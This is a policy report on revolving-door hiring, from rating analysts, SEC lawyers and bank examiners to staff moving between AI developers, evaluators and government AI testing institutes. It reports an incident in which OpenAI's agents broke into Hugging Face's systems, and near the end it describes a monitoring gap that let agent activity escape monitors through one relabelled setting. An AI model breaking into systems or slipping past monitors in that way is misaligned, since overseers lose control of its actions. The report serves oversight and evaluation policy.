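deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2015), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, set out two opposite predictions about officials who want jobs in industry. If companies hire officials in return for past favours, or for their influence over former colleagues, then officials who want such jobs will be lenient. Economists call this capture, rent seeking or a quid pro quo. But if companies want people who understand the rules and are good at the work, ambitious officials will try to become experts and to show it, which may mean being tough.

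Comparing officials who leave for industry with those who stay is not enough to show whether the hope of a job changes how they work. If those who left were tougher than the rest, the hope of a job may have made them work harder, and a hiring ban would then weaken enforcement. Or they may always have been better at the work and received more offers for that reason. In that case, a ban would keep good people in their posts longer without making anyone less diligent, though it might also deter some of them from joining.

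### Analysts who joined companies they had rated

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left these agencies to work for companies they had rated. A company may deserve a high rating, so to detect favouritism the researchers compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same company and looked at how the gap changed before the analyst moved.

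Suppose two agencies give a manufacturer the same rating. Its business then improves, and one agency raises the rating by one step. The other agency's analyst, who is about to join the manufacturer, raises theirs by two steps. Both agencies saw the same improvement, so only the extra step counts as inflation.

Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they changed jobs. They found no sign that the same analysts inflated ratings of other companies, so the analysts had not become more generous in general. By market-based measures of the companies' credit quality, the inflated ratings had also become less informative, which is hard to explain if the analysts had recognized good companies early and wanted to work there for that reason.

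The timing also suggests that hopes of a job influenced ratings. According to deHaan and colleagues, an early draft of the study found that analysts who joined a company they had rated tended to be tough raters until their last year at the agency. Geiger and colleagues found no sign in companies' accruals that auditors were lenient in the year before they moved.

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, requires rating agencies to disclose when an analyst joins an organisation that the analyst helped to rate, and to review the analyst's work. The Independence Standards Board required a similar review of a departing auditor's work. Such a review should work better for ratings, because a reviewer can compare them with another agency's ratings of the same company, whereas two firms rarely audit the same accounts.

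### Analysts hired by investment banks

The best evidence that employers reward skill also comes from rating analysts. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) followed 245 Moody's analysts who issued 24,406 ratings between 2000 and 2009. They rated securitised debt, which consists of loans such as mortgages that a bank bundles and sells to investors in slices. The investment banks that underwrite (arrange and sell) these deals often hire rating analysts. In Kempf's sample, 27 per cent later joined a prestigious bank that underwrote deals Moody's rated, and 13 per cent joined one whose deals they had rated themselves.

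Kempf judged an analyst's accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected the original rating. A separate team at Moody's made the corrections, so analysts could not protect their own records. She compared analysts who rated the same type of product at the same time, because a mortgage deal from 2006 was much harder to rate accurately than one from 2002.

An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 5.5 percentage points more likely to be hired by a prestigious underwriting bank, an increase of 78 per cent. The link between accuracy and hiring also held when Kempf measured accuracy by investors' actual losses, which Moody's staff could not influence.

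This finding could simply mean that banks choose the most able analysts. To find out whether the prospect of a job also made people work better, Kempf compared each analyst with himself or herself at other times, when a bank job was more or less likely. She did this in two ways:

- She used sudden changes in the number of investment banking jobs available.
- She used departures by other analysts who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated different securities. If several of them leave for banks, an analyst's own chances probably improve, although the securities on the analyst's desk are no easier to rate.

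By these methods, a one-standard-deviation rise in the likelihood of a bank job improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent. This very large effect depends on the assumption that hiring booms and colleagues' departures affect an analyst's work only through job prospects. The assumption might fail if, for example, a friend who has moved to a bank explains how its deals work. The sample is also fairly small, since 27 per cent of 245 analysts is about 66 people.

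Kempf also found signs of favouritism. Banks were more likely to hire analysts who had been optimistic about their deals, though optimism in general did not help an analyst get a bank job. On average, analysts who moved rated their future employers' securities about as accurately as other analysts did, but the economics publication ProMarket reports that they became less accurate on those securities in their last year at Moody's.

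An analyst can respond to both incentives at once. Suppose she rates 50 deals in a year, three of them from the bank she wants to join. She can build her reputation by taking more care over the other 47, and be generous about the three. Her average accuracy improves, but investors in the three deals get worse information than they would from an analyst with no interest in the bank.

The balance could be less favourable in auditing. A senior audit manager may spend most of the year on a few large clients, so a possible employer takes up much more of the manager's work and leaves fewer chances to show skill elsewhere.

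Kempf argues that a broad ban on rating analysts joining banks would weaken their incentive to do good work more than a ban on joining only the banks whose deals they recently rated. By that reasoning, the American audit rule is sensibly narrow, because good work can still help auditors get a job with any employer except the companies they have just audited.

### SEC lawyers and the firms that oppose them

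Law firms that defend companies against the SEC often hire the SEC's lawyers. deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the time the researchers finished collecting data, 31 per cent had left for private law firms and 58 per cent were still at the SEC.

They judged lawyers by three signs of tough enforcement: the size of the financial penalty, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally. They could not use win rates because 93 per cent of the cases settled.

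Lawyers who later joined any private firm obtained larger penalties than their colleagues in cases that involved money, but did not differ on the other two measures. The results were stronger for lawyers who joined firms with a lot of SEC work, measured by how often each firm appeared for the defence in the sample. For each extra case the new employer had defended, penalties were 28 per cent higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8 per cent more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4 per cent more likely.

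This pattern supports the idea that the lawyers were building expertise that a specialist firm would value. If the lawyers who left had just been more able, those who joined other kinds of firm should have been tougher too. Specialist firms might still be better at recognising able SEC lawyers, since they meet them in court. The researchers tried to account for this using details such as where the lawyers had studied and how long they had worked at the SEC, and their results did not change.

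They also found some signs of leniency. On some measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who later joined specialist firms if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. Such firms may value contacts at the SEC more than skill in court.

A law firm also differs from an audit client as an employer. It was not itself accused of publishing false accounts, and a lawyer who beat its clients has shown that she is worth hiring. A company that hires its own auditor has no such reason to value toughness. Cornaggia and colleagues found favouritism towards companies that later hired the analysts judging them, and Kempf found it in ratings of the future employer bank's own deals, so their studies are probably closer to an auditor's position.

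The SEC study also covers only what happens after the SEC files a case. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer's client could do far more by persuading colleagues not to file, and the SEC does not publish the names of those it investigates but never charges. The researchers looked for indirect evidence of this by studying cases with so much press attention that the SEC could hardly have dropped them, and found nothing unusual. The New York Times quoted Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who accepted the findings but doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC.

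### Bank regulators

If banks reward leniency, regulators should find it harder to get bank jobs when enforcement is strict. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested this with the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators. They measured strictness by the most severe actions regulators took in each state and year, such as ending a bank's deposit insurance or ordering it to stop a practice.

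More regulators left for the private sector when and where enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if they were trading favours for jobs. The researchers prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which regulators learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. But this would give regulators a reason to make the rules complicated, since they could later earn money by explaining them.

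Lucca and colleagues admit that their evidence is "naïve to some extent". Banks in trouble with a regulator need staff who understand it, so they may hire a lenient examiner as readily as a strict one. A test of individual examiners would have to show that strict ones were hired more often than lenient ones from the same office. Lucca and colleagues cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues that comes somewhat closer. It found that more state regulators left for private jobs where regulators had given banks harsher ratings.

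### Audit firms that hired from their own regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects American audit firms, and large firms began hiring many of its staff after a run of poor inspection results in the early 2010s. Jagan Krishnan, Jayanthi Krishnan and Steve Maex studied these hires, in work that George Mason University described in 2024. They found that the clients of firms that hired former Board staff had to correct their accounts less often. Clients at greater risk of misstating their accounts also had lower abnormal accruals, received more accurate audit opinions on their internal controls, and paid higher fees.

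The researchers attribute this to the range of work that Board staff see. Many audit partners spend their whole career at one firm and know only its methods, while an inspector has seen what works at several. But the firms were hiring because they had been criticised, and they presumably took other steps to improve at the same time. The study is therefore better evidence that former inspectors are useful than that they caused the whole improvement. It also does not show how the former inspectors treated the firms while they were still inspecting them.

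The same hiring led to a scandal at KPMG, where former Board staff tipped off the firm about the Board's inspection plans. An audit firm that knows which of its audits an inspector will choose can improve those and neglect the rest, much as Phar-Mor stocked the four stores its auditors were going to visit. The former Board staff brought KPMG expertise as well as inside information, and a waiting period would have delayed both.

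Regulators' past jobs in industry may also affect their work. McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* reports Matthew Kubic and Sara Toynbee's finding that SEC staff with past industry ties flagged fewer errors in company filings. The article suggests that a cooling-off period might be useful for new regulators as well as departing ones. deHaan and colleagues found no such difference among SEC trial lawyers who had come from private firms, but they had data on past jobs for only 195 of their 666 lawyer-case pairs.

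### The one-year bar on senior bank examiners

Since 17 December 2005, American law has barred a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for one year after leaving the regulator. Congress passed the rule in 2004, and it is now 12 U.S.C. § 1820(k). In *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), published in the Federal Register, the four federal banking agencies of the time explained how they would apply it.

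The rule covers far fewer people than the audit rule, which has a ten-hour threshold. It applies only to senior examiners, who have continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining a particular bank. The job must take up a substantial part of the examiner's time and involve routine dealings with the bank's staff. The rule does not cover someone who spends months examining only the bank's credit risk, or an examiner who divides their time among many banks. The agencies reasoned that such people are unlikely to form the close relationship with one bank that worried Congress. They may still know exactly where a bank is weak and how the regulator tests those weaknesses, so the rule does little about inside knowledge.

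The restriction applies only if the examiner also held the role for at least two of their last twelve months at the regulator. Suppose an examiner leads the work on a bank until the end of March, moves to other duties and resigns at the end of December. She led the work for three of her last twelve months, so she can't join the bank until a year after she resigns, which is 21 months after she stopped examining it. If she had moved at the end of January, only one month would count, and she could join the bank as soon as she resigned.

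During the year, the former examiner cannot accept pay from the bank, or from any company that controls it, as an employee, officer, director or consultant. If the examiner led the supervision of a bank's parent company, the bar covers the parent and every bank it owns. The rule still lets a bank's former examiner join a sister company in the same group, or a consulting firm that advises the bank, as long as she does not work on the bank's business herself.

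The penalty falls on the former examiner, whereas the American audit rule penalises the audit firm. The regulator must seek at least one of two penalties:

- an order that removes the person from the job, or bars them from the bank's affairs, and also bans them from working for any insured bank, for up to five years
- a fine of up to $250,000.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners* (2005) still had the same limits in July 2026. Penalising the examiner makes sense here because a regulator cannot stop supervising a bank when an examiner leaves to work there, whereas a company can replace its auditor.

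The head of the regulator can waive the bar in a particular case by certifying that the waiver would not harm the integrity of the regulator's supervision. The regulator has less reason to grant waivers than audit committees have to grant emergency exceptions to the audit rule.

### Whether a waiting period changes conduct

No study seems to have measured whether the bar on senior examiners changed how they treat banks. The closest evidence comes from *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), which used payroll records for the whole federal civilian workforce to study a weaker restriction on senior officials. For one year after leaving, these officials cannot contact their old agency to influence it on somebody else's behalf, or represent or advise foreign entities. But they can take a job with a company they regulated and advise it behind the scenes.

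The restriction applies only to officials whose basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. The SEC's staff were largely exempt until April 2014. When the exemption ended, SEC lawyers above the threshold became less valuable to private employers, but lawyers below it did not. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared the two groups before and after the change and found that enforcement activity increased among the lawyers above the threshold. This suggests that the hope of outside work had made them more lenient.

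The result seems to conflict with deHaan and colleagues' finding that lawyers who left for specialist firms had pursued tougher cases. The two findings may be compatible, because deHaan and colleagues studied only cases that the SEC had already filed. A lawyer could start fewer cases and still fight hard in those that went ahead.

The increase could also reflect a change in which lawyers the restriction covered. Lawyers who cared most about outside jobs could avoid it by keeping their pay below the threshold, so those who remained above it after 2014 may have cared less about leaving and been stricter all along.

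Some officials seem to keep their pay below the threshold. In 33 of the 166 agencies with enough data, Kalmenovitz and colleagues found an unusually large number of people earning just under it. They estimate that about half of those who would otherwise have earned slightly more than the threshold held their pay down, and that some gave up about $6,400 a year to do so. At the SEC, this clustering appeared only after the exemption ended, so the restriction is very likely the cause.

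Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same behaviour among congressional staff. A 2007 law banned staff from lobbying their former employers for a year if they had earned at least 75 per cent of a member's salary, and staff salaries then clustered below that threshold. According to PoliSciData, those who avoided the ban were also more likely to become lobbyists. Rules based on a person's work, such as those for auditors and bank examiners, are harder to evade, although an examiner can still ask to move to other duties early enough to avoid them.

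Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used a mathematical model to estimate that extending the restriction from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of another version of the work, puts these increases at almost 3 per cent for leniency and 0.07 per cent for recruitment, so the figures depend on how the researchers set up the model.

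All of these effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the restriction and partly because it limits whom they can contact, not where they can work. A ban on taking the job might reduce leniency more, but it might also deter more people from government work. The evidence on waiting periods is thin. The evidence on conduct comes mainly from one change at one agency, and the evidence on recruitment comes from a model. Earlier studies that Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite found that restrictions had little effect on public utility commissioners and state legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff.

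Regulators have some reason to worry about recruiting and keeping staff. Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of people who started work at a bank regulator in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. People with more education left sooner. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports the researchers' warning that limits on moving could make these better-educated staff even harder to attract and keep. A bar that covers only each bank's lead examiner, and only jobs at that bank, leaves staff free to take most other jobs.

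## Staff moves between AI developers, evaluators and government testing institutes

OpenAI, Anthropic and the other frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models and test them. Third-party evaluators and government testing institutes also test these models or review the developers' safety practices. Staff move between these organisations much as auditors move to their clients. Most of the rules that apply to these staff were written by lawmakers who had other kinds of work in mind.

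### How close the checking has become

Evaluators have usually tested a model from outside the company, by sending it questions or tasks over a connection the developer provides. Charnock, Williams and colleagues explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that such tests reveal little about how a developer uses and controls its models internally. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's.

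METR, a nonprofit evaluator, carried out the first one in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The tester found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

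In October METR published the results of a third assessment, for which one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already committed his company in September to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman had then said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

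A developer can still choose how much of this scrutiny to accept. Companies can limit evaluators' access and stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) add that evaluations usually happen because a developer agrees to them or pays for them, and that tensions had already arisen over what evaluators could publish. An evaluator that wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to please the developer, even if none of its staff wants a job there.

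These visits were long by the standards of the American audit rule, which has a ten-hour threshold. Three 40-hour weeks come to 120 hours, and even six eight-hour days come to 48. If the visits had been audits, the visitors would have had to wait before taking a senior finance post at the company.

The teams were also tiny. A large audit team can lose a manager to the client and still have plenty of people who know the work. If the only evaluator who has seen a developer's monitoring system from the inside joins that developer, the evaluating organization would lose most of its knowledge of the system and have to start again with somebody new. There would be less risk of old friends going easy on each other, though, because few of the person's colleagues would remain on the project.

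Inside knowledge also matters less for some evaluations than for others. An evaluator who looks for weaknesses in a monitoring system normally reports them so that the developer can fix them, and so has little left to reveal after leaving. But if a test relies on secret questions, someone who knew them could help a model pass without making it any safer, much as KPMG used tip-offs about which of its audits the regulator would inspect.

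### Government testers

In the United States, a centre in the Commerce Department tests AI models. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press.

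Although CAISI is small, its judgements can have serious consequences for a developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the two sides then discussed how to restore access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic told the government that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency disagreed, and the company had to make further fixes before the models returned on 1 July. A developer in that position would benefit greatly from a lenient tester.

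Outsiders would struggle to detect such leniency. Researchers could catch rating analysts favouring future employers because rival agencies published ratings of the same companies. The American centre, by contrast, has stopped publishing its research. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports that the centre was ordered to stop releasing its test findings. Without published results, outsiders cannot compare the centre's assessment of a model with another evaluator's, or see whether a tester's judgements changed before a job move.

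### Paul Christiano

Paul Christiano has worked for a developer, a research nonprofit and the government. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. In April 2024 the Commerce Department announced that he would be head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. The institute is housed at NIST, the standards agency, whose page *Paul Christiano* describes his job there as designing and running tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security.

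In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across all of OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but according to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

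He also kept his government role. The Foundation describes him as a senior technical adviser at CAISI and says that he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations there. Staying out of all evaluations matters because a harsh evaluation of a competitor's model could help OpenAI as much as a favorable one of its own. But his recusal doesn't cover his colleagues, who may still have to test models from a company whose safety committee includes somebody they know and respect.

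The closest parallel in auditing is a former audit partner who joins the client's audit committee, and American studies mostly found those ties harmless. The comparison is imperfect because those partners had generally left the audit firm some years earlier, while Christiano is still attached to the centre.

Christiano's stated views do not suggest that OpenAI chose him for his leniency. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. It is sensible to judge the committee the same way,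 because outsiders can't tell from a statement written on the day he joined how he will act when the company wants to release a model and he does not.

### Other moves

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic within ten months of leaving the institute. Under her, the institute had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025), and by December she was Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments. She used that title in *At Anthropic, we believe that AI can increase nonprofit capacity* (Kelly, 2025), which describes the company's work with more than 100 organisations.

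Kelly's new post is not closely related to model testing, and she worked on White House economic policy before joining the institute, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. She is more like an audit partner who joins a client to run its charitable work than one who becomes its finance chief. The American audit rule would probably not cover such a job. There is no public sign that her move affected any test.

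In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then replaced him almost at once. Accounts differ on whether he had been hired. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he was still going through the hiring process when the department picked someone else, while the Associated Press wrote that the centre's director was "hired and then fired within days."

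Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. If the report is right, Burns lost the post because of his old job, but apparently for political reasons rather than under a conflict-of-interest rule. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former science official at the Department of Energy, resigned after three months. As of November the centre still had no permanent head.

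Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, in January 2026. According to Anthropic, he stepped down to join the company, and the San Francisco Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuéllar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) dates the news to August. Trustees don't test models, but they are supposed to hold the company to account, so the hope of a job there could affect them in the same way.

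### How common are these moves?

Nobody seems to have published a count of these moves. The cases above came to light because the people were prominent, so they don't show how often ordinary testers and engineers move.

It should be possible to count these moves from online CVs, which AI researchers tend to post. Lucca and colleagues traced the careers of bank regulators this way. But the numbers would be small. If an institute had 60 technical staff and six left in a year, one more or one fewer of the six joining a developer would change the share of leavers who did so by 17 percentage points. Researchers would need several years of data from several institutes to compare moves under different rules.

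A useful count of staff moves would also record what each person had tested. An evaluator who joins the company whose monitoring he has just reviewed is in a different position from a chemist who checks models for dangerous knowledge of pathogens and then joins a developer she never assessed. Imhoff made the same distinction for auditors in 1978.

### What American officials can do next

Anyone who leaves a government testing institute must follow that government's general rules for former officials. Some of these rules limit whom former officials can contact, and others limit which jobs they can take. American law relies almost entirely on limits on contact.

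The main statute is section 207 of Title 18 of the United States Code. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied its one-year ban on lobbying a former agency, which applies only to officials above a salary threshold. The section also permanently bans former officials at every salary level from representing anybody else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, that involved named parties and in which the official played a substantial part.

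Under these rules, Kelly could not lobby her old agency for Anthropic until February 2026 if her salary was above the threshold. The agreement to test Anthropic's models probably counts as a specific matter with named parties, so she could never speak to the government for Anthropic about it. She could still take the job, and the statute would generally let her advise colleagues at Anthropic on dealing with the institute, as long as she did not pass on confidential information.

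Section 208 bars officials still in government from taking part in matters that affect the finances of a company they are negotiating a job with. A tester at CAISI who starts discussing a job with a developer must therefore stop working on that developer's models. Like the Independence Standards Board's rule for auditors, section 208 depends on people disclosing their job talks, but breaking it is a crime.

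Section 208 also treats an organisation's financial interests as an official's own if the official is one of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the law probably requires Christiano to stay out of OpenAI matters, as he has promised to do. It may not require his recusal from every model evaluation.

Federal ethics rules generally keep new officials away from matters involving anyone who employed them in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, although the agency can make exceptions. Christiano had left OpenAI more than two years before he joined the institute, which put him outside that period, but Burns had only just left Anthropic. If Burns had stayed on as director, he might have had to stand aside from matters involving Anthropic, one of the most important of the handful of companies the centre tests, for most of a year unless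 he got special permission.

Federal law bans some officials from taking certain jobs. One ban covers senior bank examiners. Another, in government purchasing law, forbids certain officials to accept pay from a contractor for a year if they had a leading role in a contract worth more than $10 million. CAISI's entire allocation is $10 million a year, so its staff are unlikely to have awarded such a contract, and testing a developer's model is not the same as buying from the developer. No comparable federal ban appears to cover people who test AI models.

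### British and European officials

The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its civil servants are covered by the Business Appointment Rules. Someone who has had official dealings with a company may need permission to work for it. The government can impose conditions for up to two years after the person leaves, such as a ban on lobbying or a delay before starting the job. It decides each case separately, so a tester can't know in advance whether they will have to wait, or for how long. The British rules are harder to enforce than the American ones because breaking them is not a crime.

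The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers under the AI Act. Article 16 of the EU's Staff Regulations requires former officials to tell their institution about any new job they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to work they did in their last three years there and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Former senior officials also generally face a one-year ban on lobbying their old colleagues.

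| Rule | What it restricts | Can it keep someone from taking the job? |
|---|---|---|
| US, one year, senior officials | Contacting the old agency for someone else | No |
| US, permanent | Representing others on a specific matter the official worked on | No |
| US, during job talks | Official work that affects the possible employer | No |
| UK, up to two years | New jobs and lobbying | Yes, usually by delaying it |
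| EU, two years | New jobs related to recent official work | Yes, if the institution objects |

A ban on contact helps limit the influence of friendships, because a former tester can't phone old colleagues to plead for a model. It does almost nothing about inside knowledge, which the tester can use at the developer without contacting anyone in government. Only a delay before the tester joins the developer gives an institute time to change its tests before the developer benefits from that knowledge. The British and European rules let officials impose such a delay but don't require it.

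### Evaluators outside government

Evaluators at METR and Redwood Research are not public officials, so the rules for former civil servants do not cover them unless they have worked in government. Otherwise, only a contract with their employer or the developer, or their employer's own policy, could limit their next job.

California law makes such contracts hard to enforce. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids agreements that stop people from working in a lawful profession, with few exceptions. The leading case, *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), concerned a tax manager at an audit firm who had to promise not to serve clients he had worked for until 18 months after he left. The state's Supreme Court held that the promise was void. A Californian evaluator's promise not to work for a developer it has assessed could well be void too. OpenAI and Anthropic both have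 their headquarters in San Francisco, so this affects many of the jobs in question.

An evaluator has other options under Californian law. It can require its staff to keep a developer's secrets and the evaluator's own test questions confidential, even after they leave. It can also require them to report talks about a new job, and take them off the assessment when they do. Neither measure stops anyone from changing jobs, but both are hard to police. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has set out minimum conditions for credible embedded assessments. The forum has no power to make a developer accept them.

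### Independence in the new AI laws

Several new laws and codes require evaluators to be independent. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law's safety provisions.

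California took a different approach in September with SB 813, which creates an official status for independent verification organisations, bodies that check whether AI systems meet set standards. To qualify, an organisation has to demonstrate its expertise, independence and methods to a state agency. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 does not oblige any developer to use an approved organisation, so a developer that found their standards too strict could choose not to use one.

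The American laws will take some time to affect anyone's career. The Illinois audits begin in 2028. California expects verification organisations to have official status by 2028, and its auditors have until 2029 to register. An evaluator who joins a developer in late 2026 will therefore move before any of these requirements apply. The European code is already in use, but it binds only the companies that have signed it, not the evaluator's staff.

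A requirement to be independent does not by itself restrict where an evaluator can work afterwards. An evaluator with no shares in a developer, no relatives there and no plans to join it is independent on the day she tests its model, but she could accept a job there a month later. American auditors could join their clients in much the same way until 2002.

Illinois's yearly audits will make moves from evaluators to developers a more pressing concern. When an evaluation organization assesses a developer only once, the main worry about an employee who then joins the developer is that she was lenient before she left, since there is no later assessment for her to interfere with. When the organization returns every year, she may be the person who answers its questions at the next audit. She will know how it works, and some of the people questioning her will be her former colleagues.

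## Proposals for cooling-off periods in AI evaluation

Some researchers have suggested that AI evaluators should observe waiting periods like those in auditing. The suggestion usually takes up a sentence or two of a long paper, and none of the main proposals specifies how long the wait should be.

### What researchers have proposed

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims. It calls for cooling-off periods both for auditors who join developers and for developers' staff who become auditors. It also calls for public registers of conflicts of interest and limits on auditors selling other services to the developers they audit. Some of the writers work for organisations that might do such audits, including METR.

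A long cooling-off period might exclude too many of the few people who understand the technology. If so, one proposal is to let someone who recently worked for a developer join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, while another person leads it. For example, an engineer who leaves a developer in January could join an audit of the company that starts in June. She might check whether the company's records of AI agents' activity are complete, but she would not decide what the audit covers or write its conclusions.

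The lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that research on financial audits has linked to better results. But a signature helps only if the lead auditor knows enough to challenge the subcontractor, and the organisation may have hired the subcontractor because nobody else understood the system.

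Charnock and colleagues consider three measures for evaluators who work inside a developer. Evaluators could wait before joining a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors, their organisation could rotate staff so that different people carry out successive reviews, and they could disclose their financial, professional and personal ties. A waiting period makes evaluators less tempted to go easy on a future employer, and rotation limits how friendly they become with the developer's staff.

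Rotation requires more evaluators, and each new one has to learn the developer's systems. A cooling-off period restricts evaluators' careers and may discourage people from becoming evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect disclosing and managing conflicts to be particularly important, because the field is too small to exclude everyone who has ever had a connection with a developer.

Disclosure works well for past jobs, which are easy to check, but for future jobs it depends on people reporting them honestly, as the auditors' safeguards of 2000 did.

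Kalkar and colleagues are more worried about social ties. They cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and views about the risks of AI. A waiting period would do little to weaken these ties. People who share a view of AI risk may trust each other much as the auditors in Favere-Marchesi and Emby's experiment trusted a stranger from their own firm. Recruiting evaluators from other fields, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend, would probably help more.

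### AEF-1 and the bills in Congress

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard for outside evaluations, calls for evaluators to stand aside if they or their immediate family directly hold shares in the developer, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues write that it also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence on the developer, and that their pay must not depend on the results.

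SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help people misuse biology, helped write the standard. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses in its public reports which arrangement applied. METR is funded by donations, although developers have given it access to models and let it use them for free. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it could not remove.

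None of these accounts of AEF-1 mentions a waiting period, so the standard may leave the same gap as the new laws.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a congressional discussion draft from June 2026, provides for audits twice a year by organisations that CAISI would license. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues' summaries of the two proposals include no rule about where evaluators may work next.

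Licensing would make such a rule easier to add, because the government could make a waiting period a condition of a licence. An Ohio bill, HB 628, provides for the state to revoke the licence of an evaluator whose independence is compromised. The state would then decide whether hiring an evaluator's staff compromises the evaluator's independence.

### Developers' staff who become evaluators

Under the American audit rule, a client's former controller cannot audit any period in which she worked for the client. That works because a company draws up separate accounts for each year. But a monitoring system released this year may contain code that someone wrote three years ago. For AI, it would make more sense to bar former staff from evaluating systems they helped to build, however long ago they left.

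Barring former employees from evaluating any part of their old company could make evaluations worse. When METR assessed Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents, it found weaknesses it called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. In an example given by Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so anyone could change one setting to relabel an agent's activity and avoid the monitors.

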